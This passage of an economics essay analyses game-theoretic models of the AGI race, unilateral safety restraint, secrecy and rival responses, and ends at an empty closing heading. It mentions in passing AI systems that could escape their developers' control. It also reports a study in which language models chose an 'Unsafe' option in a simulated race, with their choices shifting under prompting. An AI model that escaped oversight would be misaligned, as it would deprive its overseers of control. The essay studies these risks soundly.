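Real AI risks probably fall between these descriptions. If three developers run separate systems that can each escape control for its own reasons, their risks add up, and another developer increases the total. If all of them are approaching the same undiscovered limit with similar methods, the most reckless one largely determines the danger. Even then, extra competitors may add to the danger. In Polborn's model, the developer that cares most about winning sets the level of recklessness for everyone, and a larger field is more likely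 to include one that cares a great deal.

In the model, if a rival already has looser restrictions, a developer that tightens its own lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger. For the same reason, a race in which nobody takes any precautions is always an equilibrium, even when a safer equilibrium exists.

### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* identifies a critical market size. Firms in smaller markets expect to gain from achieving AGI, while firms in larger ones expect AGI to leave them worse off but race for it anyway. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm that had dropped out as much as one still racing, so a firm may as well compete for the prize.

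An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost each firm 40, and AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. With two equal firms, each expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40, or a gain of 14. With five, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40, or a loss of 4. But a firm that leaves the five-firm race gives up its share of the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 16. So all five keep racing, even though each would be better off if none of them did. The break-even point here is between three and four firms. It would be lower if the danger rose with the number of firms, as it does in the economists' model.

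More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when the market is above the same critical size, but can make it safer when there are fewer firms, because each firm spends part of the resources on protecting a prize it expects to enjoy. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few developers remained.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to move first. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes everything. Let W be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the chance of a catastrophe and D the loss that each player would then suffer. The expected payoffs are

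- for the first to deploy: (1 − q)W − qD − I
- for the other player: −qD

The loss from a catastrophe, qD, appears in both payoffs, so their difference is (1 − q)W − I. A player wants to be first whenever this is positive, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose W is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and q is 50 percent. The first to deploy expects to lose 60 and the other player expects to lose 100, so each would rather be first. If D doubles to 400, the expected losses rise to 160 and 200, and being first is still better by 40. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range in which players deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. This region covers every W between 20 and 220 when D is 200, and extends to 420 when D is 400.

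Extra safety work can strengthen the incentive to go first. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, being first also protects it from the rival's mistakes. The added incentive is the size of the catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference in risk. If D is 200 and the risk is 40 percent for the player's AGI and 50 percent for the rival's, the added incentive is 20. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Because it grows with D, the developers most worried about AI may have the strongest incentive to lead.

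Private liability works because only the player that deploys has to pay it. If an unsafe deployment costs that player an additional L, the advantage of being first becomes

(1 − q)W − I − qL

In the example, an L of 80 removes the advantage. Tan shows that setting L to twice D would always prevent deployments that leave the two players worse off in total, since D counts the loss of only one of them. No company could pay that much after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers put up collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Smaller amounts would still help, particularly against disasters that people survive. Sharing the prize would also remove the incentive to deploy too early, but with a D of 200 the runner-up would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize.

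The catastrophe cancels out in Tan's setup because when one player holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. Safety improves with time in the model, but the comparison between going first and going second leaves out what could be learned from a delay. The restrained developer is in a different position if its own systems create part of the danger, because its extra care then changes q. The result fits better near the end of a race, when two developers are ready to deploy and neither can stop the other.

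### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a central belief of those who favour racing, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race too.

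*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a more mathematical objection. It compares racing with a world in which nobody builds the dangerous AI, whereas Tan compares going first with letting a rival go first. If the rival holds back, a player that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, leaving out the cost of deployment, and a player that also holds back gets zero. Holding back is better if

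q > W/(W + D)

In the example where W is 100 and D is 200, the threshold is 33 percent. The actual risk of 50 percent is above it, so each player would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Mutual restraint is therefore stable in this model, whereas in Tan's model both players are trapped with the same values.

Now suppose D is 900 and the loser of a safe race loses as much as the winner gains. One player's payoffs are as follows.

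| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | Player builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −45 | −140 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −180 | −260 |

At 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by building, whatever the rival does. At 20 percent, each does better by building only if the rival builds, which makes the game a stag hunt. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if either doubts the other. Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the other will cooperate more than they need the threat of punishment, since neither wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping.

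The threshold depends heavily on what the players count as a loss. It is 10 percent when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, which is plausible for people who count their own lives and families. A company that considers only its shareholders has less to lose. If it is worth 100 now and would be worth 400 after winning, it stands to gain 300 or lose 100, so it would build alone unless the chance of catastrophe were above 75 percent. Whether rival companies face a prisoner's dilemma may therefore depend on whether their leaders consider only investors' losses or also the risk to their own lives.

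Fudenberg and Koh nevertheless find that two firms interested only in profit can restrain each other. The firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge.

Suppose that a firm at top speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, so the firms prefer mutual restraint once the hazard of racing exceeds 5 percent a year. A leading firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 percentage points of annual growth, which is worth doing for a while if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.

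If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant and below 5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain mutual restraint. Between 5 and 10 percent, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10 percent, restraint is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If safety knowledge advanced at 80 percent of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

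Fudenberg and Koh's middle range resembles the stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues find something similar in their model of two states, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states fear a loss of control enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it too little, both race, especially if they are almost level. Between these extremes, the states may face a trust problem, in which each would pause if it trusted the other. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is still limited but growing as more people see the danger.

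In these models, high risk can make a joint halt serve everyone's interests, but this is a weaker result than showing that one developer gains by stopping alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so if two firms are level and one slows down, the other becomes the leader and the hazard stays the same. A firm that already leads can gain some safe time by slowing down. In one example from the middle range, a slight leader slows until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never eased off. The leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less value than if it had raced throughout.

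## Predicting how rivals respond to one developer's restraint

The estimates of what the restrained developer loses have mostly assumed that its two rivals carry on as before. They could instead ease off, because one competitor has become less of a threat, or speed up to take advantage of its restraint. The table applies Gan's formulas to rivals that shift five percentage points of their compute between research and serving customers.

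| Rivals' research share | Restrained developer's lag | Loss of expected value if κ is 0.075 | Loss if κ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (they slow down) | none | 0% | 0% |
| 50% (they hold) | 0.6 months | 1.5% | 18% |
| 55% (they speed up) | 1.1 months | 2.8% | 29% |

These figures count only the prize. The rivals' response also determines how much safer the world becomes, so it affects both whether the developer can afford restraint and whether restraint is futile.

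### How the size of the prize decides the response

In Gan's race model, one developer's restraint affects a rival's choice of speed only by raising the rival's chance of winning the prize. Restraint also lowers the risk of catastrophe, which makes the rival's business more likely to survive, but this raises the value of going fast and of going slowly in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the rival's choice.

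A better chance of winning gives a rival one reason to speed up and another to be cautious. With three evenly matched developers, each has a one-in-three chance, and a head start changes a developer's chance most when that chance is one half. A rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half therefore gains more percentage points from each month it saves, which encourages speed. But it also expects to own more, so each percentage point adds less in proportion to what it would lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution.

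Call the prize Π (capital pi), the value that every surviving developer keeps B, and the number of developers N. Gan shows that after a small cut by one developer, the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. In terms of the total value at stake, the prize must make up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of it. The threshold is a half with three developers, two thirds with four and three quarters with five. With only two developers, the rival always slows down. In a crowded field, a modest act of restraint is therefore more likely to make competitors speed up.

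Gan's main scenario has three developers and a prize of exactly half the total. When the restrained developer delays by 18 days, its rivals' gain from speed changes by about one part in ten thousand, and they carry on as before. This result depends partly on the chosen prize, which is at the boundary below which rivals would speed up slightly.

Sharing the results of the extra safety work could also make the rivals speed up, as developers in Gan's model speed up when they all double their safety shares.

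### When one developer almost stops

A much larger cut has a clearer effect. If one of three developers drops out of contention, the other two each have about an even chance of the prize. Gan's formula for what a developer gains from arriving a month earlier, as a fraction of its expected value, is

κ × Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

where p is its chance of winning. With a κ of 0.075 and Π equal to 3B, the gain falls from 2.5 percent to about 2.25 percent as p rises from a third to a half. A month's delay then has to reduce cumulative hazard by about 7.5 percentage points to be acceptable to the rivals, instead of 8.3. That is enough to make them cut their research shares from 50 to 35 percent.

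The formula also implies that this response can occur with a smaller prize than a response to a small cut. The two remaining developers slow down if Π is larger than B, which means the winner gets more than twice as much as each loser.

Gan compares what one developer achieves with what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance under a common rule | Portion of the common rule's benefit achieved |
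|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The last row is the share that the developers would choose if they decided together. One developer that adopts it alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent but gives up almost all of its chance at the prize. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent, so the developer's own restraint accounts for about 14 of the 18 points and the rivals' slowing down for only about 4.

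*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, reaches the more encouraging result that a firm's credible commitment to restraint slows its rivals. Gan's result depends on the size of the prize and of the cut, but it also assumes that rivals believe the commitment. Otherwise, they have little reason to adjust to a slowdown that might end soon.

Such a commitment is hard to make. At a research share of 0.06 percent, another month of delay removes only about 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, but a racing developer will accept the delay only if it removes at least 8.3 points. A developer that had merely promised to stay at that share would therefore have a strong incentive to break its promise, as would rivals that had promised to match it.

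### When rivals can answer each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment. In the earlier example, the firms could restrain each other only if getting ahead of safety knowledge carried a hazard of at least 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, they might still race.

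Below 5 percent, restraint fails because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the payoff it would get if both raced. If that payoff is higher than the one from mutual restraint, no promise or threat can stop the firm from racing.

Where restraint is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader first slows down or pauses while the follower races to catch up. Both then advance no faster than safety knowledge does. An observer who saw only the first stage would conclude that the leader's restraint had backfired. With a hazard between 5 and 10 percent, a rival that intends never to slow down could also race at this stage, and the leader can't tell which kind of rival it faces until the two are level.

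A follower that slows down has less influence. Its slowdown doesn't lower the danger, which depends on the leader, and as it falls further behind, the leader loses more by waiting. This is awkward for a restrained developer that starts level with its rivals and falls behind because of its own safety work. In this model, it would help more by getting ahead first and then holding back, if it could be trusted to hold back once it was ahead.

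Leaders don't always pause, even when the hazard is high enough to sustain restraint. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would mean a long period of lost growth while existing models remained dangerous. A patient firm is more likely to pause because it gives more weight to the larger dangers that come later in a race. So a company under pressure to justify its spending this year is a less promising partner than one with patient investors.

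The firms can also support restraint with a threat. Each keeps to the pace of safety knowledge as long as the other does, and races permanently if the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is low enough for racing to be a credible punishment, the threat sustains restraint if and only if both firms prefer permanent restraint to a permanent race. A developer that slowed down regardless of what its rivals did would give up this threat, and its rivals could then benefit from its restraint without slowing down themselves.

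### Secret progress

A threat to race works only if a firm notices that its rival has abandoned restraint. If the model has rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, the hazard determines how long that delay can be before restraint breaks down. The table adds a discount rate of 15 percent a year to the earlier example.

| Annual hazard | Longest delay that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| 5.1% | 2.4 months |
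| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The figures in months and years are not literal estimates for AI. If profits, hazards and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the first two limits would shrink to about a week and five weeks. In this version, AI systems that a developer keeps internal also create neither profits nor danger. Real internal systems can speed up research and may escape control, so breaking away in secret is probably more tempting and more dangerous than the model implies.

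Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress. This would shorten the delay without requiring a company to release its models. But an evaluator helps only to the extent that the company lets it publish what it finds. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment.

### When a rival can't see that you have stopped

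Restraint can also fail because nobody notices it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. Developing the technology creates the danger, which ends when both have stopped. Each firm then keeps earning from what it has built.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race always ends while the danger is still bounded. Neither firm goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stayed at its current level. A firm at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue.

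Competition still makes firms stop later. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises steeply. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop after one year. If a one-year lead is enough to win 73 percent of the market, they stop after 1.9 to 3.5 years.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind its rival during the delay and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and both can keep racing until a disaster occurs.

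Fudenberg and Koh give a simple formula for the longest average delay at which a firm would still gain by stopping first:

longest delay = (hazard − own growth + erosion) ÷ (discount rate × own growth)

Own growth is the rate at which continued development raises a firm's profits, and erosion is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. In the paper's example, the hazard is 100 percent a year, own growth is 50 percent, erosion is 25 percent and the discount rate is 10 percent. The longest delay is then 15 years, although a continuing race would on average end in disaster within a year. Slow news is therefore a minor problem when the danger is that obvious. But with a hazard of 60 percent and a discount rate of 50 percent, the longest delay is 1.4 years.

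Even when firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going for a while, because each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the news arrives fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly as long as the delay in receiving it.

### When a rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", but it could equally be a company that thinks the danger is imaginary. Restraint can then arise in two ways, and faster news affects them differently.

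Two firms can agree to stop on the same date, but each might be tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If firms learn quickly whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof has little downside, which makes a joint stop harder to sustain. Learning quickly does help when one firm stops first and hopes the other will follow, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner.

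Faster news can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. In the example with a hazard of 100 percent, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is one that would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms could stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

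Little trust is required in this example because the danger is so extreme. When news takes six months on average, a firm will stop first if it sees at least an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With a hazard of 60 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, the same formulas give a threshold of 43 percent. Below the threshold, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both would have been willing to stop.

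The model fits a complete halt better than an extra five points of safety research. A real developer can also resume work after halting, so other developers would be slower to trust its halt, but it would lose less by trying one. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work.

### Is openness dangerous or helpful?

Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can be dangerous because teams in their race model usually take fewer precautions when they know one another's capabilities. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, by contrast, a lack of information can cause restraint to fail when it would otherwise have held.

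Emery-Xu and colleagues explain part of the disagreement. When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, but they may cut safety drastically to get ahead if they find they are close. The second effect is strongest when the slightest lead is decisive, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

That effect weakens when luck plays even a small part in who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is less risky when every side knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high, meaning that capability largely determines the winner. Openness is therefore most dangerous in highly decisive races, where unilateral restraint is also ruinous.

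Secrecy can also make a rival look more threatening than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to take up atomic research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The rest of the disagreement comes from timing. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its precautions once, so learning about a rival can't help anyone enforce a bargain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward or punish a rival for what they see it do. They need to know about its actions, such as whether it has stopped or sped up, whereas the dangerous information in the Armstrong model is how capable a rival is.

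The restrained developer could, in principle, reveal how it divides its compute without revealing much about its capabilities. An auditor could confirm that it puts 45 percent of its compute into research without publishing its test scores or methods, though anyone who knows its total compute can estimate how far behind it will fall. Even if rivals can verify that the developer is holding back, they may still prefer to let it do the safety work for everybody. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when overall safety depends more on the eventual loser's precautions, because each side then relies on the other's efforts.

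### The AI race as an experiment

The models assume that competitors calculate well. An experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, examined how people respond to a rival. Participants played in pairs. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

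The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players shared it if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A loser kept its earnings from the rounds, no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

The data supported neither of the main predictions the experimenters had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

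An exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people found that the opponent's last move mattered most. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Players were likewise more likely to choose Safe after an opponent's Safe move, though they were far from reliable in matching either move.

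The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead made no difference or slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

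The rules may explain why even a 90 percent maximum risk didn't deter people. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each can expect 59 points. If one player instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player has only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect 99 points. The smallest lead decides the race, as in the Armstrong model. People might have been much more cautious if a half-step lead had only improved their odds of winning.

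Companies also differ from pairs of strangers in a short game because they have boards and investors and can negotiate. The setback in the experiment hit only the player who caused it, so the participants had no shared catastrophe to avoid. In the models, avoiding such a catastrophe is one of the main reasons rivals hold back.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants.

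| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was almost exactly as reckless as the average human, but otherwise not very similar. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of what humans did, accounting for 48 percent of the influence that a statistical model assigned to five features of the game. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models, while GPT-5.4-nano had no single strong predictor. Humans also differed from one another far more than copies of most models did.

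It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 questions and tasks. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, which may do better.

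Instructions also changed the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, a pattern similar to what fear of falling behind might produce in people. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. A simulation that uses language models to predict how OpenAI or Google would respond to a slowdown could therefore produce whichever answer the prompt suggests.

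### What developers say they would do

The leaders of frontier developers have mostly said they are willing to slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements fit a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to slow down if the others do, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma, who would do better by racing regardless, could say the same things if insincerity carried no penalty.

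Amodei went further in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported it. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies, as Fudenberg and Koh note.

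These replies are evidence of how rivals respond to a proposal for joint restraint, but they are little evidence of how rivals would respond to a developer that had already slowed down alone. Anthropic hadn't slowed down, and METR assessed that Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

The clearest case of one company matching another is OpenAI's promise to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access. But such access takes little compute away from research, so a company can match it without slowing down. It could still matter later by shortening the delay before rivals notice that a developer has abandoned restraint.

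### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have stated in their safety policies how they might respond to rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic similarly said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small.

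This reasoning matches Polborn's model, in which nobody gains by staying stricter than the least careful developer. It also resembles the conditional strategies in Fudenberg and Koh's work, except that the clauses let a company lower its standards when a rival is careless without committing it to raise them when a rival is careful. The restrained developer couldn't rely on the clauses to make its rivals slow down, though its caution would at least give them no excuse to lower their standards.

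Conditions like these can be sensible for one company but risky if every company adopts them. A single careless release, or a mistaken report of one, could lead several developers to relax their safeguards in turn. OpenAI's promise to check first and to announce any change reduces that danger.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, came closer to a joint commitment. Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it alongside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It calls for internal controls, outside audits, board oversight and a team at each company that makes sure the controls work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

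Gan expects no slowdown from the Accord because it lets each company set its own speed. Each developer still gains just as much from arriving early. The text suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense later, but that wouldn't change the incentive to arrive early.

It also does little to help the restrained developer see what its rivals are doing. The companies don't have to publish the audit results, so a rival can't use them to check whether anyone has slowed down or broken away. Requiring the companies to report their research compute to a common auditor as well would address this directly, and would be a much smaller step than limiting their speed. They might agree on such a requirement at their regular meetings, but Gan cites a law firm's warning that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

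The Accord shows that rivals will sign the same safety commitments when a government brings them together and nobody has to give up speed. Testing how rivals respond to one developer's restraint would require a developer that had visibly cut its research share, and figures for its rivals' shares before and after. There seems to be no public case of this. Even if there were one, rivals might have slowed down at the same time because chips were scarce or customers were spending less, so the figures alone couldn't show that the restraint was the cause.

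## A complete worked case, and how such assessments go wrong

The restrained developer in the running example starts level with its rivals, but disputes about restraint often concern the company that is ahead. Suppose a developer has finished a model that two rivals, level with each other, will match in four months, and its safety team wants three more months of testing before release. As in Gan's model, the winner of the prize ends up with two thirds of the total value and each loser with a sixth.

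### What three months of testing costs

The tests delay the finish by the full three months because they come at the end of the race. The same halt at the start of Gan's 18-month race would delay the finish by only 1.1 months. The case also assumes that research on the next model waits for the test results, which is harsher than assuming it continues during the tests.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the median model version's revenue falls by 67 to 78 percent in its first year. If revenue declines at a steady rate from the original release date, even when the release is delayed, a model released three months late loses 24 to 32 percent of its lifetime revenue. This leader should lose less because its old model keeps selling during the tests and the new one still comes out a month before the rivals match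 it. Gan's model leaves out sales, so the loss calculated below does too.

### How the contest treats a leader

With a head start of d months over two level rivals, Gan's contest function gives the leader a chance of winning of

1 ÷ (1 + 2e^(−κd))

The tests reduce d from 4 to 1. The last column of the table shows what a developer that started level with both rivals would lose by taking the same three months.

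| κ per month | Leader's chance without the tests | Leader's chance with the tests | Leader's loss of expected value | Loss for a developer that started level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 40% | 35% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 40% | 23% | 25% |
| 1 | 96% | 58% | 30% | 46% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 91% | 7% | 50% |
| No limit (first to arrive always wins) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A developer that starts level with its rivals loses more from extra safety work when the contest is more decisive, and it loses most in an all-or-nothing race. If three developers are tied, any delay puts the careful one last, and in a decisive contest the prize then goes to someone else. The all-or-nothing race is the best case for a leader, because if it tests for less time than its lead, it still finishes first and takes the whole prize.

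The leader's loss peaks at about 32 percent, when κ is about 0.7. Luck in the contest then has a standard deviation of a little under two months, so it matters a great deal whether the lead is one month or four. When κ is 0.075, the standard deviation is 17 months, much larger than either lead. When κ is 3, it is about 13 days, and a lead of one month is usually enough to win.

The loss also depends on how much of its lead the developer uses up. With κ at 1, the developer loses 4 percent of expected value from the first month of testing, 9 percent from the second and 16 percent from the third. A company in such a contest may easily be able to accept the loss from one month of tests even if it can't accept the loss from three.

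In the all-or-nothing race, the leader has to be sure how far ahead it is. If it spent five months on tests, it would lose the prize, and with it 75 percent of its expected value. It would lose just as much by testing for three months if its rivals were really two months behind. The leader can't rule that out, because rivals keep their newest models in-house, and a one-in-five chance that they are that close already means an expected loss of 15 percent.

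The base case uses a κ of 0.075, because customers can switch to a later model and because the earlier results use the same value. This value probably makes restraint look better than it should. It gives a developer a year ahead of two tied rivals only a 55 percent chance of the prize, so anyone who thinks a year's lead would almost guarantee the prize would need a higher κ.

### Does the lost lead come back?

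If capability doubles every year, a four-month lead makes a developer 26 percent more capable than its rivals, and a one-month lead makes it 6 percent more capable. The compounding model multiplies the lead, measured in months, by θ each generation. Pausing research to test before every release takes another three months off the lead each generation.

| θ | Lead three generations later, no extra tests | Tests before this release only | Tests before every release |
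|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | almost none | almost none | 3.6 months behind |
| 0.63 | 1.0 months | 0.3 months | 5.8 months behind |
| 1 | 4 months | 1 month | 8 months behind |
| 1.28 | 8.4 months | 2.1 months | 9.7 months behind |

A θ above 1 hurts a developer that starts level. A leader that tests once stays ahead and its remaining lead grows, though it has given up most of the lead it could have had. But with θ at 1.28, the leader could keep testing before every release only if it were still at least 10.7 months ahead after the first round.

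The base case takes the middle value, 0.63. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer some support for a value below 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff if one more point on a capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9 percent and rising. These figures describe the whole field, so they are only indirect evidence about whether one company's lead grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that the gap in compute between frontier developers and smaller ones may shrink if revenue doesn't grow fast enough to justify ever larger investments.

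With θ at 0.63, a four-month lead shrinks on its own. If this developer's lead has been steady, it must be gaining about a month and a half on its rivals in every generation for some other reason, such as having more chips. In that case, three generations after a single round of tests, it has recovered most of the lead it lost and is 3.3 months ahead.

### What the tests earn, and whom they protect

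This leader would still release first after the tests, so it doesn't face the pressure that causes premature release in Choi and colleagues' model. Its choice is nearly the same as that of a firm without rivals. Because no rival releases before it does, it also can't learn from a rival's mistakes while it waits.

The case includes no extra sales from safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to expect some, since businesses that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe and so would pay more for access to a safer one. But nobody has measured how much more. For accidents that hurt only the developer, the case uses the same illustrative figure as before, with a lower risk of incidents worth 1 percent of the company's value.

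The case uses Gan's lower figure of 25 percent for the chance of a shared catastrophe and assumes that each developer causes a third of the hazard. It also guesses that the tests remove a fifth of the leader's share. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 23.5 percent, and the leader's expected value rises by 1.9 percent. If all three developers ran the same tests, the chance would fall to 20.6 percent. With a starting risk of 75 percent, the leader's own tests would raise its expected value by almost 10 percent, more than it loses in the contest.

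Fitting κ to the lower risk would give a much smaller value, so keeping it at 0.075 makes the tests look more burdensome than they would in the fitted model.

### What the rivals do with three months

With κ at 0.075, the leader's delay hardly changes a rival's incentives. With κ at 1, each rival's chance of the prize rises from 2 to 21 percent, and what it gains by arriving a month earlier rises from 5 to 31 percent of its expected value, so both rivals have good reason to speed up.

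The rivals have little time to respond, though. With four months to go, a rival that moved five percentage points of its compute from customers to research would finish only about five days sooner. To gain the month it needs to draw level, it would have to raise its research share from 50 to 94 percent and practically stop serving customers. The base case therefore assumes that the rivals carry on as before. If the leader had announced its plan at the start of the race, the rivals could have gained that month with a research share of 60 percent.

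Rivals might also slow down, as they do in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, if they believed the leader's commitment. Roussel and colleagues find a less cooperative outcome in their model of two states. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is moderate, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. Their formulas then imply that the leader should pause even if the laggard races and a catastrophe would be no worse than losing. But the laggard keeps racing unless a catastrophe would do it harm of at least twice the value of winning.

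How the firms behave after the rival catches up can matter more than the delay itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a slight leader slows until its rival draws level. The leader loses 1.5 percent if the rival then keeps racing. If both firms instead keep to the pace of safety knowledge from then on, the slowdown leaves the leader about 7 percent better off than racing would have.

### The verdict, and what would overturn it

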